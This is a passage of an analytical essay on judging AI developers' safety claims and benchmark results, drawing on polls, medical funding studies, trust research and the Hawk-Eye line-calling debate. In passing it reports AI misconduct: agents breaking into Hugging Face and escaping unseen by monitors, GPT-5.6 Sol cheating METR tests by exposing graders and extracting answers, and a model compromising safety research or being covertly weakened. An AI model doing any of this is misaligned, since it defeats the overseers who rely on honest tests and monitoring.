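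Suppose a developer publishes a finding that will cost it money or embarrass it. A listener might think the developer would publish such a finding only 30 per cent of the time if it were true, because companies like to hide bad news. But she might also think it would publish a false one only 2 per cent of the time, because it has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. By her estimates, the developer is 15 times as likely to publish the finding if it is true as if it is false, which raises a belief of 20 per cent to 79 per cent. The trusting listener in the hacking example changed her belief by less, even though she expected the developer to report nearly every true finding.

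In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model sometimes did things it had no permission to do, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A company that sells access to its models usually loses revenue when it holds one back, and gives its rivals time to catch up.

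A reader might think beforehand that there is a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault of this kind. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI would shelve the model and cite safety if the fault were real, and a 5 per cent chance if it were not. Once OpenAI does so, she is 81 per cent sure that the fault is real. A reader who shares Sharka's suspicions might raise the 5 per cent to 30, because the model might have been disappointing or too expensive to run, and safety is a more respectable reason to give. Managers might also want a reputation for caution, or want people to imagine how powerful the withheld model must be. This reader is only 42 per cent sure. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos drew similar suspicions.

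OpenAI did have selfish reasons to be careful. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and shortly before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra it had disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, as Gioino reported. Another incident might have hurt it far more than a late release, so the decision may not have been much of a sacrifice. But this hardly weakens the evidence, because a motive undermines a report only if it would have been just as strong had the report been false. The wish for publicity is such a motive, but the fear of a scandal mostly isn't, since it gives a company a reason to shelve a model only if the model misbehaves.

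Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI believed its tests. It is weaker evidence that the tests were valid, because a company can sincerely act on a bad test. It is also little evidence of whether OpenAI's reassurances are true, since a company can hold back one model and still play down faults in the models it sells. If OpenAI released an almost identical model a few weeks later, it would have sacrificed little by shelving Astra, and a suspicious reading of its decision would be more plausible.

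An admission is weaker evidence of candour when the company could hardly avoid making it. According to Gioino, OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and it published a report revealing that its monitoring had missed what the agents were doing. Both admissions are easy to believe because they make the company look bad. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so keeping quiet may no longer have been realistic. Readers can accept the facts while giving OpenAI only modest credit for candour.

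### What polls on trust measure

Most Americans distrust AI companies, though pollsters have asked about this in very different ways. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults, conducted from 18 to 29 June, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Verasight asked, in its own paraphrase, whether AI companies' proposals for regulation are genuine attempts to protect the public. Only 9 per cent thought so, while 43 per cent thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and nearly half chose neither view.

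Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models. The government got 30 per cent and Anthropic 14 per cent, so more than half chose neither. The two were in a public dispute over a new model at the time. Republicans favoured the government by 38 per cent to 9, and some were probably taking sides in the dispute as much as judging either one's competence at testing.

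Anthropic (2026) ran a much larger survey, of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from YouGov's online panel, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. The question was whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. AI companies came last at 15 per cent, behind state and local government (19), the federal government (20), international bodies (20) and independent experts (43). Publishing a result that ranked its own industry last went slightly against Anthropic's interest, but the company was also promoting a policy of mandatory independent testing, and the low figure for companies helps the case for that policy.

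The polls from autumn 2026 are just as unflattering. In a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September, 74 per cent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies (margin of error 3.5 points), according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos asked a narrower question in an online poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society (margin of error 3 points).

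Britons view AI companies no more favourably. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that about three in five view them unfavourably. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) has the broadest wording. It is a single question to Americans, dated 13 November, that asks about "the leaders of major AI companies" without mentioning safety, tests or any particular company.

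None of these questions was about whether people believed a particular test result. Someone who answers "not trustworthy" might be thinking of jobs, electricity bills or social media. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). If he is right, much of the distrust is older than any AI evaluation and cannot be a response to one.

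People can distrust AI companies in general without rejecting what they say. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent distrusted the companies' leaders and 73 per cent were concerned that future systems could threaten humanity's existence, so at least 47 per cent of the sample must have held both views. These people share a fear that several of the distrusted leaders have publicly expressed. Similarly, 69 per cent of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55 per cent of all respondents thought a slowdown would be good, while 13 per cent thought it would be bad. The polls do not show that the companies' warnings worked, because people may have reached these views without the companies' help.

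Warning of danger has not made AI leaders popular. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey that asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted named technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. About 76 per cent distrusted Amodei, who often warns of danger, and around 70 per cent distrusted Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who thinks there have been too many warnings. Many respondents may have known little about either man, so the small gap between them means little. But the survey does not support the idea that warnings easily win public affection.

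General trust seems to be connected with views on AI policy. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while people who trusted the government more were more inclined to. These findings concern what people want done about AI, not whether they believe an evaluation score.

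In terms of Bayes' rule, general distrust of a company probably raises a listener's estimate of how often it would make a false report. But the same person's estimate can vary widely between reports, perhaps from 60 per cent for a result that makes the company look good to 2 per cent for one that makes it look bad. To measure how much the source affects belief in a particular result, researchers have to show people the same result attributed to different sources.

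### Experiments with doctors

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. Each doctor read three summaries. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), or mentioned no funder.

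The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and they were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in the rigorous trials. But when the summary named a drug company as the funder, they rated the trial less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug, whatever the trial's quality. They had the greatest confidence in trials funded by the government agency.

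The researchers thought this was a problem and argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, not its funding, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard Law School recounts. A doctor disagreed in *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012), arguing that neither a summary nor a full article can contain every decision made during a trial. The company may have left an earlier failure unpublished, switched the main outcome for one that looked better, or compared its drug with a weak alternative, and the trial would still look rigorous. On this view, readers can infer something about the parts of a trial they cannot see from who funded it.

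Rigour should count for more, as the doctors' critic says, and the sceptical doctor is right to give funding some weight. It is harder to say how much. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a list of scandals does not show how common bias is or whether other funders are free of it. Better evidence comes from a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, cited in *The reporting of funding in health policy and systems research*. The review found that industry-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely than others to report favourable results on whether a treatment works, and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

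A rough calculation shows what a bias of that size could do. Suppose half of new drugs work, and independent trials give favourable results for 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 20 per cent of those that don't, so that half of all independent trials are favourable. If company trials are favourable 27 per cent more often, and the whole excess comes from drugs that don't work, then companies get favourable results for 47 per cent of their useless drugs. A favourable independent trial raises the probability that a drug works from 50 to 80 per cent, while a favourable company trial raises it to 63 per cent. Company results would deserve a smaller discount if companies tend to test drugs with better prospects. Even if they don't, ignoring company trials would discard useful evidence.

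Later experiments did not find the same reaction to funding. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used summaries of 75 real trials, all funded by industry and favourable to the drug. They randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read one summary with no funding information, with the funder's name, or with both the funder's name and the researchers' financial ties. Compared with no funding information, average confidence on a 0–10 scale was 0.2 points higher with the funder's name and 0.4 points lower with both, but neither difference was statistically significant. However, the researchers had planned the study to detect only a large effect, and the result for both disclosures is still consistent with a fall of as much as 1.3 points.

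In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to judge a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. The trial either favoured the new drug or found it no better than an existing one, with important side effects. Half the summaries disclosed that a drug company had funded the trial. The disclosure made almost no difference to credibility, which averaged 4.64 out of 10 with it and 4.76 without. Yet when asked about funding in general, the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, averaging 8.0 out of 10. Their general distrust did not carry over to the trial they were judging, which is a good reason for caution with the polls on AI companies.

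The Dutch psychiatrists did find bad news more believable, rating the unfavourable trial 0.81 points more credible than the favourable one. If they had reasoned about interests, they should have given the most credit to an unfavourable trial that a drug company had paid for, but the difference in ratings was the same with and without the disclosure of that funding. The experiment cannot show which of two explanations is right. The psychiatrists may distrust all good news about drugs, whoever it comes from. Or they may have assumed that a drug company had paid for any trial of a new antipsychotic, in which case the disclosure added no information and every unfavourable result looked like a report against interest.

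The American study may conflict with the two later ones because its doctors knew that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, and each read several summaries with different funders. The French and Dutch doctors did not know the purpose, and each read one summary with the funding information near the end. People probably discount a result when something draws their attention to the source's interest, and often forget to when nothing does. In arguments over AI, critics constantly draw attention to the developer's interest, and the developer's name is on the system card, so readers of AI results are probably closer to the American doctors, although nobody in these experiments was reading about AI.

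### Whether trust is lost faster than it is gained

So far we have treated the listener's opinion of the source as fixed, but each report the source makes also changes that opinion over time. The psychologist Paul Slovic proposed that it falls more easily than it rises. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he called trust fragile and blamed conflicts over risk on the workings of participatory democracy and on technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust, rather than on public ignorance or irrationality.

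*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes an earlier study in which researchers gave people 45 pieces of good or bad news about the management of a nuclear power plant. One piece of good news was that the plant kept good records, and the matching bad news was that its records were poor. Bad news lowered trust in the managers more than good news raised it.

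This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose a well-run plant keeps good records 98 per cent of the time and a badly run plant 70 per cent of the time, and a neighbour thinks the plant beside her is equally likely to be either kind. Her confidence that it is well run should rise from 50 per cent to 58 per cent if she learns that its records are good, but fall to 6 per cent if she learns that they are poor. Good conduct is weak evidence because both kinds of plant show it most of the time, while bad conduct is strong evidence because it is rare in a well-run plant.

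Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, so it isn't limited to nuclear power. But in two American surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), people's existing trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply also affected how they responded, which suggests that the kind of news is only part of the explanation. Eiser and White conclude that people tend to trust news that agrees with what they already think. Someone's initial trust in a company, or hostility toward it, can therefore lead them to dismiss news that contradicts their view.

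Other critics think Slovic treated two kinds of trust as one. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception*, a review of this debate, describes their distinction between social trust, which rests on shared values and survives setbacks, and confidence, which rests on a record of meeting certain standards and is lost when that record is broken. These critics argue that earlier studies mostly measured confidence. If so, a company that asks the public to rely on its safety record should expect a single failure to do it serious damage. The incidents of summer 2026 were failures of this sort.

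The arithmetic behind the asymmetry also allows trust to rise quickly when a source does something good that a bad source would seldom do. Suppose honest developers prominently publish their embarrassing results half the time and self-serving ones do so 10 per cent of the time. A reader who is 50 per cent confident that a developer is honest should become 83 per cent confident after seeing one such publication. A reassuring result before a launch would barely change her confidence, because both kinds of developer publish those. Real readers may not respond this strongly, since the Dutch psychiatrists paid little attention to who had funded the bad news. Eiser and White also report that news about policies affects trust more than news about single events, so a standing rule to publish unfavourable results would probably do more for a developer's credibility than shelving one model.

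## Whether outsiders can check the result

Readers who can check a result themselves have less need to guess how honest its source is. To repeat the invented virology test, an outsider would need the model, the 200 questions, the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the raw records of what the model wrote. Leaving out even one of these, such as the number of attempts, can make a score misleading. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 30 per cent of the time. If the developer gives it ten attempts and counts the question as solved when any of them succeeds, the model will solve it 97 per cent of the time. Two developers could therefore accurately report 30 and 97 per cent for the same model.

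### Why developers withhold the details

Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping most of this private, including that the model itself may be too dangerous to release. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, but held back Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, so most outside testers could not test it.

Test questions have to stay private because developers train their models on text from the internet, so a model may already have seen a published question and its answer. Researchers call this problem contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmer's fix for one problem after seeing a snippet of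 the description. Models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced parts of solutions, sometimes word for word.

A harness may contain trade secrets or cost too much for outsiders to run. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, notes that several of the card's strongest results depend on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Raw records are also sensitive because they can contain the test questions, a working exploit, or reasoning that a rival could use to train its own model. Even a scoring rule may be worth hiding if somebody could train a model to satisfy it.

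Sometimes outsiders can't check a result because two organisations' precautions conflict. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to test Fable 5 on its private questions because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize was protecting its questions, and Anthropic presumably wanted the records to detect misuse. Both policies were reasonable, but together they left the public without a score. A suspicious reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had arranged to avoid an awkward test.

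A sound reason for secrecy looks like evasion because a developer with something to hide would give the same reason. Suppose honest developers withhold their raw records 80 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 95 per cent. If a reader starts out 50 per cent sure that a developer is dishonest, learning that it has withheld its records should raise that figure only to 54 per cent. This kind of secrecy is weak evidence of bad faith, although it leaves the reader with nothing to check.

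The number of attempts is different because nobody can use it to attack a bank or train a model. If honest developers omit it 10 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 60 per cent, the omission should make the same reader 86 per cent sure that the developer is dishonest. It therefore helps to ask whether a developer's stated reason for withholding information applies to the particular item withheld. Schneier had a strong case for requesting Mythos Preview's overall false-alarm rate, because the rate would not have revealed any unpatched flaw.

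Anthropic weakened its own case for secrecy with Fable 5. The model's system card disclosed a safeguard that made it worse at helping people develop other advanced language models, without telling the user. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was weak or the safeguard had weakened it. The argument for hiding such a safeguard is that people who know they have been blocked will reword the request. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, in a statement to WIRED reproduced by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. Anthropic then revised the card to say that an Opus model would take over such requests. Anyone who had learned that Anthropic had hidden one reduction in performance could reasonably wonder whether it had hidden others.

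Readers can still check some things without running a model. Simula's reviewers, for example, compared the claims in Anthropic's card with the card's own figures. The card included tests by the UK institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers objected that Anthropic had given this result little prominence, under a reassuring headline.

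### The experimenters' regress

An outsider who has everything needed to rerun a test can still get a different answer, and somebody then has to decide which of the two tests went wrong. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has followed the search for gravitational waves since 1972, calls this problem the experimenters' regress. Running an experiment takes skill that nobody can fully write down. Collins (2018) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that the only reliable sign that someone has run it properly is therefore that it gives the right answer, which is what the two sides dispute. A scientist whose result fails to repeat can always reply that the second experiment was badly done, and Collins thinks this defence can continue almost indefinitely.

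Collins's main example is the American physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that large aluminium bars in his laboratory were picking up gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's account, reports that Weber claimed about seven detections a day, far more than theories of the universe allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics also criticised five of them. When Collins interviewed the physicists, they judged one another's experiments partly by reputation, personality, the size of the university and nationality.

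The physicists also tried calibration, feeding each detector a known electrical pulse to see how well it responded. The critics' detectors seemed at least as sensitive as Weber's. But the comparison assumed that a pulse applied to one end of a bar affects it much as a gravitational wave would, and at least one researcher did not accept that. Weber eventually lost the argument, which Collins attributes largely to a few determined critics who got everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

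Feiten objects to this reasoning because scientists may have used personal criteria even though good scientific ones were available. The physicist Allan Franklin also criticised Collins at length, and Collins replied that he had never called Weber's critics irrational or said that replication was impossible. The modest version of the regress is hard to deny, and it is enough for AI evaluation. When two tests disagree, people need a reason to prefer one besides liking its result. In the argument over AISLE's small models, for instance, both sides blamed the set-up, but they could examine what each model had received.

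A similar disagreement arose in July 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI began to suspect the test because of the result, much as Weber had.

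OpenAI then objected that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and that the harness dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Both had good reasons for their choices. ARC Prize's plain harness was meant to give every developer the same conditions and make a model's weaknesses easy to see, while OpenAI's matched its products, which keep reasoning and summarise long conversations.

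### What counts as real use

The two organisations disagreed about which set-up better resembles the situation people care about. Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who wrote several books with Collins, argued in a 1993 article on testing that every test of a technology depends on a judgement about such a resemblance. When a car maker crashes a car with a dummy inside, the result applies to real accidents only if the dummy is sufficiently like a passenger, and crashing more cars with the same dummy will not show whether it is.

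The gap between the two harnesses became very large with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best score as 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on one that uses OpenAI's methods for summarising and keeping reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the second harness. On the standard harness, oddly, it scored higher with effort set to none (35.2 per cent) than at low effort (17.5 per cent). Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes the harness keeps. This is a guess, but it would support OpenAI's diagnosis.

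A company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's products should probably care more about the 99.9 score, while someone comparing developers has better reason to use the 62.7. The choice is harder for anyone comparing Astra with people. People remember their thoughts from one move to the next, which is a reason to prefer the second harness, but nobody designed the test conditions to suit human players.

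OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure spread alongside Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW made the same comparison. The comparison exaggerated an advance that was already very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent on the standard harness. The regress did not lead to deadlock here. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, OpenAI could run both set-ups, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score under separate labels.

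The outside tests of Fable 5 raised the question of which model's ability a score describes. Anthropic screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any flagged prompt, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Testers who connected their own software to Fable 5 received a refusal for flagged prompts and could choose whether to send them to Opus 4.8.

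*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how the treatment of refusals changed results on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18 per cent, in second place, when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56 per cent, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures. If the two scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 gave about two in five of the correct answers behind the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave nearly the same result, 75.14 and 74.92 per cent. Another company, Artificial Analysis, published a blended score that put Fable 5 first, with Opus 4.8 having handled roughly 8 per cent of tasks.

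A refusal leaves a biology student without the answer she needs, so the lower GPQA score describes her experience better. Measuring how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed requires a test without the screening, which outsiders could not run on the public version. A score with the screening would not stay current for long either, because Anthropic could change the screening at any time.

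METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol was over the scoring rule. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its usual harness. On one task it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark it, and on another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) arrived at three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating:

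| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The first rule underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, and the last credits it with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

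METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This was sensible, but a reader who distrusts those scores or that trend cannot independently confirm the conclusion. METR had also seen confidential material, and OpenAI had to approve the text, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. People can now cite METR for a figure of 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on whether they think the danger is exaggerated or understated.

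### A record of faulty benchmarks

Many benchmarks also have ordinary flaws. Most of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed lacked uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so a reader usually could not tell a small lead from luck. About 12 per cent took all their questions from whatever data were easiest to get, and another 27 per cent took some. *EvalSafetyGap* also cites a European Commission review that identified nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including bad incentives and gaming.

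Some of the best-known benchmarks have turned out to be badly flawed. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier set, and three experts reviewed each problem. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent, were therefore faulty. A model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

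OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the advice later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which a mostly automated review judged 200 tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. The best models were passing 80.3 per cent of the tasks, more than the share either review judged sound, so they must have passed some broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

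FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI runs with support from OpenAI and keeps unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version, released a month later, dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch repaired 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post and not a strong source, reports that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

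Keeping FrontierMath's problems secret protected the benchmark from contamination, but it also stopped most mathematicians from finding the mistakes. SWE-Bench Pro has public tasks, which outsiders can check. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. But models can memorise public tasks, so protecting a benchmark from both contamination and undetected mistakes requires a trustworthy outsider to inspect private questions.

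### How far to doubt the next result

Given this record, it is reasonable to suspect that a new, unaudited benchmark has serious faults, but less reasonable to assume that those faults make models look better than they are. Contamination, copying and lax tests raise scores, but wrong answer keys and tests that reject good solutions lower them. If the report about FrontierMath is right, its errors made models look less capable than they were, which doesn't support the view that companies exaggerate.

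How much a benchmark's faults matter also depends on the claim being made. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject every correct answer, and one model solves 60 of the sound tasks while another solves 50. The better model still ranks higher. But if the developer adds safeguards only to models that score above 70, no model can ever trigger them. Faults that lower scores therefore undermine a reassurance that a model is below a danger threshold, but not a warning that it has passed one. Contamination has the opposite effect because it raises scores, which is a good reason to ask whether a model with a frightening score could have seen the questions beforehand.

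The audited benchmarks are also not a random sample of AI tests. People examined them because they were popular or their scores looked strange, and two of the three consisted of automatically marked programming tasks. The audits are weak evidence about AISI's simulated network attack, for example, where the model either completed the 32 steps or did not. Readers can still doubt that the simulated network resembles a real company's, but this is the problem Pinch raised, and correcting an answer key would not solve it.

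A published correction should lower confidence in the old score. But because admitting a mistake is embarrassing, the correction can also raise confidence in the organisation that published it, and so in its next result.

Some corrections deserve less credit because they suit the organisation making them. OpenAI looked for faulty marking among the programming problems its model had failed, and investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness after a disappointing score. A search that starts from failures will tend to find the faults that lowered a score and miss those that raised it. But OpenAI also reported that its own model had seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified, and it publicly reversed its advice on SWE-Bench Pro. Both embarrassed the company, so they are better evidence of candour.

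A reader who hears of five corrections from one laboratory and none from another could easily decide that the first is sloppy, when the second may not have looked for errors. It is unclear how the public reacts to corrected AI benchmarks, but the reaction probably depends on whether the organisation found the fault itself. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic listed its corrections at the front, including fixes to charts that named the wrong model and to a wrong setting for one benchmark. Few people would think worse of a company for corrections like these. But the same list also recorded the change to the hidden safeguard, which Anthropic had made only after other people complained.

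## Measured error and perceived fairness

The anger over Anthropic's hidden safeguard was mostly about how the company had behaved rather than any particular number. People may accept a result because they think its error is small or because they think the process behind it was fair. Tennis helps separate these reasons because it has used a fallible machine to settle line calls for about 20 years.

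### Hawk-Eye and the ball that was 1 mm in

Hawk-Eye films the ball with several cameras, and a computer estimates its path between frames and the patch of court it touched. At 120 frames a second, the rate a cricket website reported in 2004, a 150 mph serve travels nearly two feet between frames. Spectators see a clean animation in which the ball is plainly in or out.

In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Rafael Nadal challenged an out call on one of his shots, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball touching the line by 1 mm. Roger Federer and the television audience had seen it land well behind the line, and Federer asked the umpire to turn the machine off. The umpire refused, although he seemed to agree that the ball had landed long. Collins and Evans used the call in their 2008 article *You cannot be serious!* to argue that broadcasters should show Hawk-Eye's possible error along with its verdict.

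Hawk-Eye's website gave a mean error of 3.6 mm. Collins and Evans treated this as the average size of the error in either direction. They supposed, as an illustration, that the errors follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with no lean to one side. The standard deviation of such a curve is about 1.25 times the mean error, or 4.5 mm. If nothing beforehand favoured one position of the ball over another, the ball was out whenever the machine had placed it more than 1 mm too far in:

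P(out) = Φ(−1 / 4.5) = Φ(−0.22) ≈ 0.41

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The machine was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong about this ball. If it had measured the ball as 5 mm in, the chance that the ball was actually out would have been 13 per cent, and at 10 mm about 1 per cent.

A more accurate machine would not have helped much. Collins writes in *Out! Goal! The ball was in! But could Hawk-Eye get it wrong?* (The Conversation) that Hawk-Eye later claimed an average error of 2.2 mm. That would lower the chance that the ball was out from 41 to 36 per cent. Hawk-Eye's own figures are also hard to reconcile, since its document *ELC How it Works* (2016) gives a mean error of 2.6 mm in the official tests of 2006.

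Hawk-Eye's makers objected that their errors do not follow a normal distribution. According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis’s Ball-Caller?*, the Cardiff researchers answered that they could not use another distribution unless the company released more of its mathematics, which it did not do. The objection is fair, but it matters less for this ball than it seems to. If every error up to 7.2 mm in either direction were equally likely, the mean would still be 3.6 mm and the chance of a wrong call would be 43 per cent. A much more sharply peaked curve gives 38 per cent.

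The answer would change more if most errors were tiny and a few were very large. But the International Tennis Federation (ITF), which approves these systems, allows no error above 10 mm in its tests. If that limit also holds in matches, at least 29 per cent of errors must exceed 1 mm for the mean to be 3.6 mm. If those errors are split equally between the two directions, the chance that the ball was out is at least 14 per cent.

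The company's test record was a stronger argument. Paul Hawkins, who founded Hawk-Eye, said it had got every one of more than 1,000 tests right, according to the Everett Herald's *Accuracy of line-calling system questioned*. How impressive this is depends on how many balls landed close to the line. The ITF told Collins and Evans that about a tenth of the balls in its own tests land within 5 mm of it. If the same was true of Hawkins's 1,000, about 100 balls were that close, and the machine should have called around 30 of them wrongly, assuming its errors followed a bell curve. A literally perfect record would then mean that the errors were far smaller than the company's own average suggests.

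But "right" may have meant something looser. The ITF allows a wrong call on a ball that lands up to 5 mm outside the line, as long as the measured position is within 10 mm of the true one. Its spokesman accepted that Hawk-Eye could miscall a ball close enough to the edge. Hawkins said the system wasn't infallible, "but it's pretty damned close".

None of this was a reason to trust what Federer saw. High-speed photographs on Hawk-Eye's website showed that a fast ball can brush the line, skid, and rise well beyond it, so that it looks out to everyone. The Next Web (2025) cites a study in which umpires were wrong on 27 per cent of the calls Hawk-Eye reviewed. The study treated Hawk-Eye's rulings as correct, and players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong, so the figure exaggerates how often umpires err. Even so, few people in tennis claim that human judges are more accurate overall.

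### Who decides the close calls

Players did not need to believe the 1 mm error figure to accept Hawk-Eye's calls. The New York Sun's *Despite Doubters, Hawk-Eye Proves Its Worth* reported that they had accepted the system with little resistance, although almost all would admit to some scepticism if pressed. The rules applied equally to both players, either could challenge a call, and the answer came within seconds. In Dubai in 2007, Mikhail Youzhny won a point on a challenge even though he, Nadal and the umpire all thought the ball was out.

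Collins and Evans compare this to the bails in cricket, the small sticks on top of the wicket. If a ball brushes the wicket and no bail falls, the batter is not out. Nobody calls the bails inaccurate, because the rules define a hit by whether a bail falls. Tennis could likewise define "in" as whatever Hawk-Eye reports, and a player who lost a close call would complain of bad luck. Collins and Evans dislike this solution, partly because it could teach the public that such machines make no errors.

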